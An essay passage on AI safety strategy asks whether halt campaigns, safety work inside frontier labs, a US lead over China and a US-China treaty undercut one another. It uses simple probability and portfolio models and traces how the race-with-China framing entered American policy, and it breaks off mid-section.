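# Do AI Safety Strategies Undercut Each Other? Halt Campaigns, Work Inside Labs, the Democratic Lead and International Treaties

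## Which strategies does the AI safety community pursue at once?

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, campaigners, policy analysts and donors who believe that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take control away from it, and who work to prevent that. It has no formal membership or leadership. Some work at nonprofits and universities, some in government, and many at the companies that build advanced AI.

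Most people in the AI safety community fear losing control of AI. Engineers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and they have only weak methods for finding out what goals a system has picked up. "Alignment" means making those goals match the ones the developers intended. Artificial superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at everything of strategic importance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence would probably be misaligned if companies built it soon, and that human extinction would be the likely result. It also warns of terrorists using AI for mass killing, a war between great powers over AI, and a regime that uses AI to make itself permanent. Many people in the community think extinction is far less likely than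 MIRI does, but still too likely to ignore.

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. Some campaign for a halt to AI development. Others take jobs inside the companies, try to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, or work towards a treaty between the United States and China. Nobody knows which of these strategies will work, which is a reason to back several. But the strategies can affect one another. For example, a campaign that persuades safety researchers to quit an AI company changes what goes on inside that company. Pursuing all four may therefore raise or lower the chance that at least one works.

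### Frontier labs, chips and export controls

A frontier lab is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The safety community argues most about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

An AI chip is a processor that performs the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run a frontier model. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. Training one frontier model takes many thousands of AI chips. Strategists care about chips because they are physical, unlike algorithms, which a person can memorise and take elsewhere. A data centre draws power, occupies land and gets its hardware from a small number of factories, so a government can count the chips, inspect them or refuse to sell them.

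An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of a product to foreign buyers or requires a licence for it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, on terms that have changed several times.

### Halt advocacy

Halt advocates want governments to stop the development of more capable AI worldwide until researchers can show that continuing is safe. They hope public alarm will create the political will for an agreement that buys time for alignment research. It is uncertain how much time the research needs, but Barnett and Scher think the moratorium might have to last decades. They also concede that neither the consensus nor the will for it exists today, so for now they ask countries to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional machinery to shut down dangerous projects if governments ever decide to. In their own comparison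 of scenarios, they mark the halt as difficult to implement and as an incomplete strategy.

MIRI argues for a halt in writing, while PauseAI, a protest group with national branches, organizes demonstrations. Hundreds of people marched behind its British branch in London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and one of them told the reporter that "Nobody will win this race." Protests have been smaller in San Francisco, where the AI companies are. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, spoke there.

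People who call for a halt ask for different things. The San Francisco protesters wanted each lab to promise to stop if every other lab in the world did, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. Those who go furthest think a lab should stop whatever its rivals do, and that its staff should quit and tell the world why. The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in order to argue against it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a position in between, in which one lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others do not follow.

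The case for a halt rests on pessimism about engineering and some optimism about diplomacy. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, neither China nor the United States gains anything by reaching superintelligence first, because a misaligned system would be equally fatal whoever built it. States that understood this would have strong reason to cooperate. Barnett and Scher list the political feasibility of a halt among the assumptions readers are most likely to dispute.

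### Inside-lab work

People who take safety jobs at frontier labs usually reason that the technology is coming whether or not they take part, so it is better if some of the people designing and testing it are afraid of it. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) adds a technical argument. It says that work on "prosaic" alignment, the everyday techniques that make current models behave as intended, may teach researchers something that carries over to superintelligence. At the least, it may let them safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could for alignment research.

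Employees can also influence a company from inside. They can argue against a decision before the company makes it, and Halberstadt thinks that a resignation, especially one coordinated by several employees, carries far more weight than a refusal to apply. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explains that a company would listen because it is scared that its staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, and that it will then struggle to keep and hire the people it needs.

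The safety teams of the three big labs are the most obvious example of the strategy of working inside labs. Anthropic as a whole is arguably another, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and have long presented it as the more responsible company. The strategy also includes outsiders who work closely with a lab. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops.

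A recent decision at Anthropic is the kind of result insiders hope for. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred others were following. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that the safety staff caused the delay.

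Alexander takes the case for working inside labs to its conclusion in what he calls Plan C. Safety-minded companies build powerful AI first, spend whatever lead they have on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes an exchange in which Alexander gave a really good version of this plan a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment in a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander had derived his figure from his overall 25% estimate of catastrophe, not from a study of the plan. The figure matters less than the two beliefs behind it, that alignment is hard but probably manageable with methods close to today's, and that governments will probably not agree on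 a stop in time.

### The lead strategy

Supporters of the lead strategy want the United States and its allies to reach the most powerful AI before China does. Whoever gets there first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position that no other country can effectively challenge, and supporters would rather a democracy held it. They also argue that a lead improves safety directly, because a country that is well ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Their main tool is export controls on chips, along with better security against model theft.

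Barnett and Scher attribute the ambitious version of this strategy, in which the US government takes over the effort and races to superintelligence, to Amodei and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for it in a widely read 2024 essay series. Barnett and Scher oppose the strategy, and their description emphasizes dominance more than a supporter's would, but their list of what has to go right is useful. The United States must keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, align the resulting system, turn a technical advantage into a lasting political one, and avoid becoming a tyranny. A supporter must therefore believe that alignment can be solved in whatever time the lead provides, and that China will not agree to restrain itself, or will do so only from a position of weakness.

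Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that the lead strategy hardly differs from Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he finds the same argument in the openly domineering talk of American technologists and in Alexander's careful reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He is right about the structure, but the two plans name different rivals. Alexander's safety-minded company has to beat other companies, including American ones, while the lead strategy could in principle succeed with a careless American lab in front. Alexander also treats Plan C as a fallback and would prefer a deal with China.

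### The treaty strategy

That deal, which he calls Plan A, illustrates the treaty strategy. The United States and China each race partly because they expect the other to, and an agreement that bound both would remove that reason. The agreement must work even though neither would take the other's word. Alexander describes how in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would all register with the government and submit to inspection. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove what code they are running. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. He answered readers who saw this as a global surveillance state by saying that Americans already regulate Xanax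 in much the same way. The comparison fits the other rules better than the shutdown provision, since no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

MIRI's governance researchers also want an international agreement, because a worldwide halt would have to take that legal form. Amodei wants one as the last step of the plan he published in September 2026. In Huamani's summary of the plan, outside evaluators come first, then coordination among labs with help from democratic governments, and then an approach to "authoritarian governments", with China as the acknowledged difficulty.

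Treaty supporters can disagree about how hard alignment is. A treaty might freeze development for decades or pace it for a few years, and a government could sign one because it fears terrorism or its rival, even if it doubts that AI will ever escape control. But all supporters have to believe that hostile states will keep an agreement when cheating is easy to see.

### Where the beliefs conflict

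Some people support several of these strategies at once, as Amodei's name under three of them shows, but the strategies can still conflict, because insiders help the labs continue work that halt campaigners want stopped. Halberstadt raises the objection that safety work may speed a company up, since it cannot sell a model that misbehaves. The same work may also prevent a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten governments but short of a catastrophe, on which many hopes for a halt depend. He answers that the labs have no shortage of talented applicants, and that a job turned down by a worried candidate would go to somebody equally skilled who does not care about extinction. If so, staying away does not slow the lab. But then most of the technical work would get done either way, and the case for taking the job rests on what a worried employee would do differently, such as choosing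 research with some chance of scaling to superintelligence or resigning at the right moment.

Researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI are also divided over whether to continue, and some researchers are calling for a pause in training, according to a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and relayed in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

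The lead strategy conflicts with the treaty strategy because it treats China as a rival, and the treaty needs China's signature. Barnett and Scher think that if China knew the United States was trying for a decisive advantage, it might threaten war. Even without a threat of war, if China saw chip controls as part of such an attempt, it would have reason to doubt that an American offer to negotiate was sincere. A treaty supporter would reply that the United States needs something to offer.

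People in the field described these conflicts well before the events of 2026. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI in 2024, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, five respondents thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were founded partly out of concern about AI safety, was probably a bad thing. Daniel Filan compared it to discovering that people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Three respondents complained that the community was too close to the labs. Three called advocacy for a pause a mistake, while one supported it. Nora Belrose, one of the critics, argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more abrupt once it ended, and push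 research to places with looser rules. Ben Cottier wanted more time for alignment but granted that regulation might slow careful countries while reckless ones carried on, which is the standard objection to a halt among supporters of a democratic lead.

The counts are small, the interviewer did not claim the sample was representative, and each count includes only the people who raised the subject. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the strongest advocates of a halt are missing, and three respondents had elsewhere favoured slowing AI down in some way. The interviews don't show how common either view was. They do show that respondents, between them, named both "supporting the leading labs" and "advocating a pause" as errors by the community, at a time when its members were doing both.

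By November 2026 the argument had moved from whether each strategy was wise to whether one damages another. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander claims that many steps that improve the odds of a global pause reduce the chance of survival if the pause fails and the world has to fall back on safety-minded labs. A pause needs mass awareness, informed politicians and the technology to verify a deal. The fallback needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously, and a campaign that tells those people to quit leaves the companies without them. Mowshowitz accepts the general principle but thinks it is often false of the particular steps Alexander has in mind. He expects many of those steps to help both plans, to different degrees. He also agrees that the world as a whole should work for the pause while preparing for its failure, but he thinks it is much less obvious whether any one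 person or organisation should do both.

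## When does pursuing several strategies work as a hedge?

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about how badly a campaign for a global pause damages the fallback. Nobody has measured the damage, but a simple probability calculation shows how large it would have to be for the campaign to do more harm than good. The same calculation shows when several strategies make a good hedge and when a funder would do better to pick one.

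### What spreading money does for an investor

The usual case for spreading bets comes from finance. Markowitz (1952) argued in *Portfolio Selection* that an investor who cares only about expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probability, has no reason to hold more than one security, because a mixture can at best match the security with the highest expected return. He thought diversification was plainly sensible, so he concluded that investors must also dislike variance, a measure of how widely the possible returns scatter around their average.

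Mixing two holdings lowers the variance unless their returns are perfectly correlated, meaning that they always rise and fall in step. Take two holdings with the same variance, σ², and put a share x of the money in the first. Write ρ for the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Markowitz's equations then give:

variance = σ² × [1 − 2(1 − ρ) · x(1 − x)]

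Splitting money evenly between two equally risky, uncorrelated holdings halves the variance. The split removes only a quarter of the variance if the correlation is 0.5, and none if it is 1. Markowitz compared an investor who owns sixty railway securities with one who owns some railways, some utilities and some mines. The railway portfolio is less safe because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance".

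His argument also assumes, in a footnote, that the returns do not depend on what this particular investor buys. That is reasonable for most investors, since buying a railway share does not make a mining company less profitable. But political strategies work by changing what other people do, and the same people often decide what happens to the other strategies. Chip controls and a treaty both depend on how China reacts, and a halt campaign may draw staff away from work inside labs, so a funder who backs both strategies in either pair may change their returns by doing so.

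Correlation and interference are easy to confuse, because in both cases a second strategy adds less than it seems to. Two strategies are correlated if they tend to succeed or fail together, whether or not one affects the other. They interfere if pursuing one makes the other do worse. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman 2006) makes a similar distinction in reliability engineering, between failures that set off other failures and failures with a common external cause. The DC-10 airliner described in *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman 2004) is an example of a common cause. It had three hydraulic lines in case one broke. None of them damaged the others, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident destroyed that part.

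A funder whose strategies are correlated should look for one that rests on a different assumption. If the strategies interfere with each other, adding such a strategy doesn't help, and the funder has to change how people carry out the existing ones or drop one.

### Two strategies, either of which would be enough

Suppose that success with either of two strategies would prevent a catastrophe, and that each has, for illustration, a 30% chance of working if pursued alone. Suppose also that there is enough money to fund both fully.

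If two strategies each have a 30% chance of working and are independent, both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so at least one works 51% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, the second works only when the first does, so the chance that at least one works stays at 30%.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between. Suppose both strategies need politicians to take AI risk seriously, which has a 50% chance of happening, and each then has an independent 60% chance of working. Each still has a 30% chance overall. If politicians do take the risk seriously, the chance that both strategies fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the chance that at least one works is 84%. Halving that gives an overall chance of 42%.

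The chance that at least one strategy succeeds can also be higher than if the two were independent. If one works only where alignment is easy and the other only where it is hard, they never succeed in the same circumstances, so their chances add up to 60%. This is a hedge in the strict sense, because each strategy can succeed where the other fails.

Now suppose the strategies' outcomes are independent, but pursuing both cuts each one's chance of success from 30% to 20%. At least one then works 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, which is still better than the 30% from one strategy alone. The pair does worse than a single strategy only if interference cuts each one's chance by almost half, to below about 16%. That threshold is the value of q at which 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.3.

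| How the two strategies are related | Chance of each | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| They work in different circumstances | 30% | 60% |
| Independent | 30% | 51% |
| Both need a condition that holds half the time | 30% | 42% |
| Independent, but each weakens the other | 20% | 36% |
| Perfectly correlated | 30% | 30% |
| Independent, but each weakens the other severely | 16% | about 30% |

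When strategies are correlated, less interference is needed to make pursuing both worse than pursuing one. If the two strategies that depend on politicians also interfere with each other, and each one's overall chance of working drops to 20%, the chance that at least one works is only 32%. To match a single strategy pursued alone, each now needs about an 18% chance, up from about 16%. If the two are perfectly correlated, any interference that lowers both chances makes the pair worse than one strategy.

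One strategy can harm another without being harmed in return. Suppose a funder already backs a strategy with a 30% chance of success and is considering a second that would cut that chance to 20%. The second strategy matters only in the 80% of cases where the first now fails, so it needs a better than 12.5% chance of success in those cases to more than make up for the lost 10 points. If it doesn't reduce the first strategy's chance, adding it helps as long as it has any chance of success in those cases, however much the first strategy hinders it.

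This helps explain why people who agree that a halt campaign would seriously harm the labs' safety teams can still disagree about whether to run one. Alexander gives a good version of Plan C a 90% chance of success. If a campaign cut that to 80%, it would need at least an even chance of achieving a pause to be worth it, because Plan C would probably succeed without it. Someone who gives Plan C only a 10% chance, and thinks the campaign would halve it, needs the campaign to work only a little more than 5% of the time.

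### When success takes both

Sometimes neither strategy is enough on its own. A halt might help only if alignment researchers use the extra time well, and they might need more time than they would get without a halt. If two such strategies each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that both work is only 9%, and funding just one achieves nothing.

When both strategies must succeed, correlation helps. The chance that both work is 9% if they are independent, 18% if both need politicians to take AI risk seriously, and 30% if they are perfectly correlated. Interference does proportionally more damage than when one success is enough. If it cuts each strategy's chance from 30% to 20%, the chance that both work falls from 9% to 4%.

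Complementarity, where one strategy makes another more likely to work, matters most when success requires both. If each strategy raises the other's chance of working from 30% to 40%, the chance that both work rises from 9% to 16%, a gain of more than three quarters. Where either is enough, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 51% to 64%, a gain of about a quarter. A funder who thinks success takes both should therefore care more about whether the strategies help each other than about whether they rest on different assumptions.

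Writers disagree about whether success requires several strategies or only one. Barnett and Scher call a halt an incomplete strategy, which suggests that it must be combined with another. Alexander's Plan C is closer to a case where one strategy is enough, because a safety-minded company that used its lead well would not need a treaty.

### How one strategy changes another's chances

Strategies can affect each other through reputation, a third party's reaction, scarce money and people, and the rules that earlier strategies leave in place for later ones.

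A third party is a government, a company or anyone else outside the safety community whose behaviour changes in response to a strategy. Supporters of the lead strategy often describe AI as a race with China, and a politician can use that description to argue against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Vice President Vance warned at the Paris AI summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and put it to military use. His remarks do not show that he got the argument from anyone worried about extinction.

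A safety measure can also make a third party less careful. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, cites research finding that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. Similarly, a government that thinks the labs' safety teams have the problem under control may see less need for a treaty.

Outsiders often do not distinguish between groups that worry about the same thing, so one group's reputation can affect another's. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argues that policymakers have less use for neutral experts on AI than they once did, and that advising them now looks more like ordinary political advocacy, which takes allies and political capital. If he is right, a legislator annoyed by one group's demands may refuse to meet another. A respected researcher could also make a campaigner's worries sound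 reasonable.

Strategies also compete for money and staff, even when they have no other effect on each other. American nuclear plants competed for guards after regulators ordered tighter security following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) cites evidence that hiring many guards quickly, while other plants were doing the same, lowered standards and shortened training at some plants. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a different problem, a lack of organisations that can use new money well. Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI labs either to give nothing or to give so much to the few existing advocacy groups that the groups overreach and provoke a backlash. He wants funders to build up a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

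The last channel works over time, because the laws, institutions and grudges that one strategy leaves behind affect which strategies can follow it. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three plans. "Cooperative Development" means ordinary national and international regulation, "Strategic Advantage" is close to the ambitious version of the lead strategy, and "Global Moratorium" is a worldwide halt. The analysis finds that moving from ordinary regulation to either of the others is fairly easy. Moving from a race for dominance to cooperation is much harder, because the race damages the trust that cooperation needs. A halt can give way to regulated development, but if chips keep improving during the halt, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

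The analysts do not test these judgements against historical cases. If the judgements are right, a funder should care about the order of the strategies as well as the mix, because trying regulation first and a race later keeps more options open than the reverse.

### Adding a third strategy, or a fourth

The AI safety community has at least four strategies, and two that work well together as a hedge may stop doing so when others are added. Sagan made this point about nuclear guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he wrote that people, unlike backup machines, know about each other and may slacken if they expect someone else to catch a mistake. An extra guard might also turn out to be working for the attackers.

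In the model that Bunn takes from Sagan, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness is zero. Bunn thought subtraction was implausible and instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force as a whole then became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, and although its effectiveness eventually declined, it never collapsed.

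The same difference matters for strategies. Suppose again that one strategy has a 30% chance of working, and that adding a second cuts each one's chance to 20%. If every further strategy lowers each one's chance by another 10 points, the chance that at least one works is 30% with one strategy, 36% with two, 27% with three and zero with four. If every further strategy instead cuts each one's chance by a third, the figures are 30%, 36%, 35% and 31%. The two versions give the same result for a pair, so someone who had only seen two strategies together could not tell which was true.

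Adding people can also make each one more effective. Bunn notes that some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose. A bigger force might stand and fight. Political movements may have a similar threshold if politicians ignore a cause until enough different people support it.

Sagan's critics and followers have mostly argued from models. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three explanations of why extra guards might backfire. Bunn thought the question needed data, and that mock attacks on real plants could supply some. There is no comparable way to test how a treaty negotiation would go with and without a protest movement.

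### Dividing a fixed budget

So far, the second strategy has cost nothing. A funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one strategy to support another. Suppose two strategies are equally good, so that spending the whole budget on either is worth r, and let x be the share that goes to the first. If the strategies do not affect each other, and each pound does as much good as the last, the total is r however the funder divides the money. Interaction adds a term:

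V = r + g · x(1 − x)

V is the expected value of the whole budget, and g measures how strongly the strategies affect each other. It is positive if they help each other and negative if they interfere. The term x(1 − x) is zero when all the money goes to one strategy, because that strategy has nothing to interact with. Its maximum is one quarter, when the money is split evenly.

If g is positive, an even split is the best choice, and if g is negative, it is the worst on average. Suppose r is 30 and g is −20, in percentage points. Spending everything on one strategy gives 30, a 90/10 split gives 28.2, and an even split gives 25. The first shifts away from a single strategy do the most damage, since moving the first tenth of the budget lowers the result by 1.8 points, while moving from 60/40 to 50/50 lowers it by only 0.2.

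The term x(1 − x) also appears in Markowitz's formula for variance, where it affects only the risk. The average return on a mixture in his model is the weighted average of the returns on its parts. When strategies interfere with each other, the same term enters the average return, so spreading the money can lower that return.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, favour splitting money between strategies. If the first million pounds spent on a strategy does more good than the tenth, giving some money to each is worth more than the simple formula suggests. Whether a split is worthwhile depends on the combined effect of interaction and diminishing returns. Leicht describes a field with few organisations able to absorb money, and returns in such a field may fall steeply enough to justify a split despite some interference.

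The combined allocation across all funders also matters. If two equally rich donors back rival strategies, each has concentrated its money, but the community's money is split evenly, which is the worst allocation if g is negative.

### Why a cautious funder might still split

A cautious investor will accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance. If a funder subtracts a penalty from V for each unit of variance, the even split is better whenever it reduces the penalty by more than the loss from interference. That is harder to achieve the more correlated the strategies are.

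But it isn't clear why anyone should care about variance here. An investor can end up a bit richer or a bit poorer, but a funder trying to prevent extinction mostly cares about whether humanity survives, and should choose whatever makes that most likely.

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) describes an imaginary disease, "x-pox", that has infected an entire community and will kill everyone who goes untreated. One of two drugs works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. The health agency can give everyone the same drug, so that all live or all die, or give each drug to half the population and be certain of saving half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either. A single patient does not have this choice, because she can take only one drug.

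If superintelligence would kill everyone, humanity is in the position of the single patient, and no split between strategies is certain to save half the world. The patient would take both drugs if they were safe together, so what matters to her is how they combine. Manski himself says that diversification may be impossible when people's outcomes depend on one another, as in climate policy. Governments could set different rules for different polluters, but everyone lives with the same climate.

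A better reason to split is that the funder may not know which strategy is sound. Suppose one of two strategies has a 60% chance of working if fully funded and the other has none, but nobody can tell them apart. Backing one strategy gives either a 60% chance of success or none. An even split, with the same interference as before, gives 25% whichever strategy is sound. A funder who thinks each strategy is equally likely to be the sound one should still back only one, since that gives 30% on average. But a funder who doesn't trust any such probability, and wants above all to avoid betting everything on a strategy that could never work, can reasonably accept the 25%.

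Manski's rule for this kind of caution, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. When a familiar policy is worth W and a new one is worth somewhere between L and U, the new one should get a share of (U − W)/(U − L). If a familiar strategy has a 30% chance of success and an untested one has between 10% and 60%, the untested one should get (60 − 30)/(60 − 10), or 60% of the money. This formula assumes that the two strategies do not interact, and interference between them would change the answer.

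Splitting also lets the funder learn. If x-pox arrives in two waves, the agency can try both drugs in the first wave and give everyone in the second the one that worked. In Manski's example of a new school programme, the share of pupils who receive it rises from 32.5% to 100% over four years as the results come in. An AI funder could similarly learn from early signs, such as whether a government responds to a proposal, but may not get many rounds. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), an essay on AI safety strategy, starts from a forecast that superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Damage from interference may also last after the funder changes course.

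### Hedging when nobody trusts the probabilities

The most developed argument for this kind of hedging is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* deals with cases where people cannot settle on one set of probabilities, or on how much different outcomes matter. In its main example, a charity does 100 to 200 units of good for poor people, but its effect on farmed animals could be anything from 300 units of harm to 50 of good, because the people it saves may eat more meat. A charity for farmed animals might, in turn, harm wild ones. The essay proposes spending one part of the budget on the poverty charity, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals, so that all three groups benefit even on the pessimistic estimates.

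An AI funder could apply the same idea to beliefs about AI. A mix of strategies might look better than doing nothing both to someone who thinks alignment is easy and to someone who thinks it is nearly impossible, even if each thinks part of the mix is harmful. The essay also argues that people should count the side effects that work on one cause has on another, which many organisations ignore because they work on only one.

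But the calculation assumes that the charities' effects are independent of one another. The essay argues that dropping this assumption does no harm, since a portfolio that was safe on the pessimistic estimates will still be safe. That is true if the effects are only correlated, but not if the charities interfere with one another, because adding up the worst cases only works if funding one charity does not make another's worst case worse. Chip controls, for example, might worsen the worst case for a treaty campaign.

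Nicolas, a reader of the essay, raised another objection. If a portfolio beats doing nothing, and its effects on people and animals can be added up, then at least one charity in it must beat doing nothing on its own, so why not give everything to that one? The author replied that sometimes the effects can't be added up, because nobody knows how to weigh a chicken's welfare against a person's, and that some donors also want a better chance of making some difference.

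The objection is stronger for AI strategies, which mostly aim at the same outcome. A funder who is willing to estimate how likely alignment is to be hard can add up each strategy's effects and choose the best one. But the objection assumes that the strategies do not help each other. If success requires both a halt and good alignment research, neither is worth anything alone, but the two together may be worth a great deal.

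Another post on the forum, *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, goes further and suggests splitting the money equally. It summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal about investors who are equally unsure about every option and want to protect against the worst case. The more unsure they are, the closer an equal split comes to being the best choice. The post applies this to charities on two conditions: each extra pound must do no more good than the last, and giving to one charity must not change the returns from others. It explicitly allows returns to be correlated, but because of the second condition, the result doesn't support an even split between strategies that interfere with each other.

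Krakovna (2017) had already made a similar argument about research in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, published by the Future of Life Institute. She argued that because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, teams should work from different assumptions so that at least some of them will be right. Even a controversial research programme, such as MIRI's, is then useful if it covers assumptions that no one else is exploring. This is a good argument for research, where a wrong assumption usually just wastes work. Teams may compete for the same grants, but one team's theory seldom makes another team's experiment fail. A political campaign that rests on a wrong assumption can also provoke a government or discredit its allies.

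*Foundational Beliefs* extends the portfolio argument to politics, arguing that different strategies suit different outcomes and that nobody knows whether China will invade Taiwan or which party will control Congress. A treaty to pause AI might be a great option in some futures but is not realistic if the United States and China are at war. Work on verifying a treaty could be vital or irrelevant, while making labs more transparent would be useful in many cases. If strategies do suit different futures, they are close to the best row of the table, where their chances of success add together.

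But the essay mostly treats the future as unaffected by the strategies. The lead strategy might make a war with China more or less likely, and so might a serious negotiation. A funder might back chip controls in case talks fail and treaty verification in case they succeed. If the controls make relations worse, the funder is also changing the odds that the talks succeed.

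## Does the case for beating China hurt safety rules at home?

The lead strategy may also weaken other strategies inside the United States. Some politicians use the race with China as an argument against safety rules. If they are more convincing because people who fear AI have endorsed the race, the lead strategy hurts halt advocacy and much milder proposals too.

### How the race entered American policy

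*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of the claim that America is in an AI race with China. Liu retold much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears of losing began in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Defence contractors also found the claim useful. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

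Safety-minded analysts talked about a race for a different reason. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. WIRED traced the key work on the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. These people had overlapped at a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded the think tank, the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, deny rivals the chips, and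 offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they liberalised. Aschenbrenner published his essays the same year, then launched a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The labs and their investors used competition with China to argue for government money and looser rules. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. In 2025 OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and gave beating it as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the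 lead on AI."

The Trump administration still aimed to beat China at AI but changed what counted as winning. Several of its officials do not expect AGI soon, and David Sacks, then its AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. People have now used the goal of beating China to argue for both chip controls and chip sales, as well as for bigger government budgets and lighter regulation.

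Most of this is on the record in testimony, contracts, grants and advertisements, but the influence on policy is inferred. Liu writes that a cluster of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking, and her evidence is that they shared people, money and ideas with it. Officials might have reached the same view without them. Motives are even harder to establish because, as Liu acknowledges, a lobbyist who profits from a claim may also believe it. The most direct evidence in her article is one official's conclusion that Altman's story was "just being used as a sales pitch." Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, so the article is not flattering to its backers.

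### How a safety rule becomes a gift to China

According to the interference argument, safety advocates first accept, sincerely or for the sake of argument, that America must beat China. Opponents of regulation treat that as common ground and add that oversight slows America down. Politicians then reject safety rules, and above all a pause, on the grounds that they would help China.

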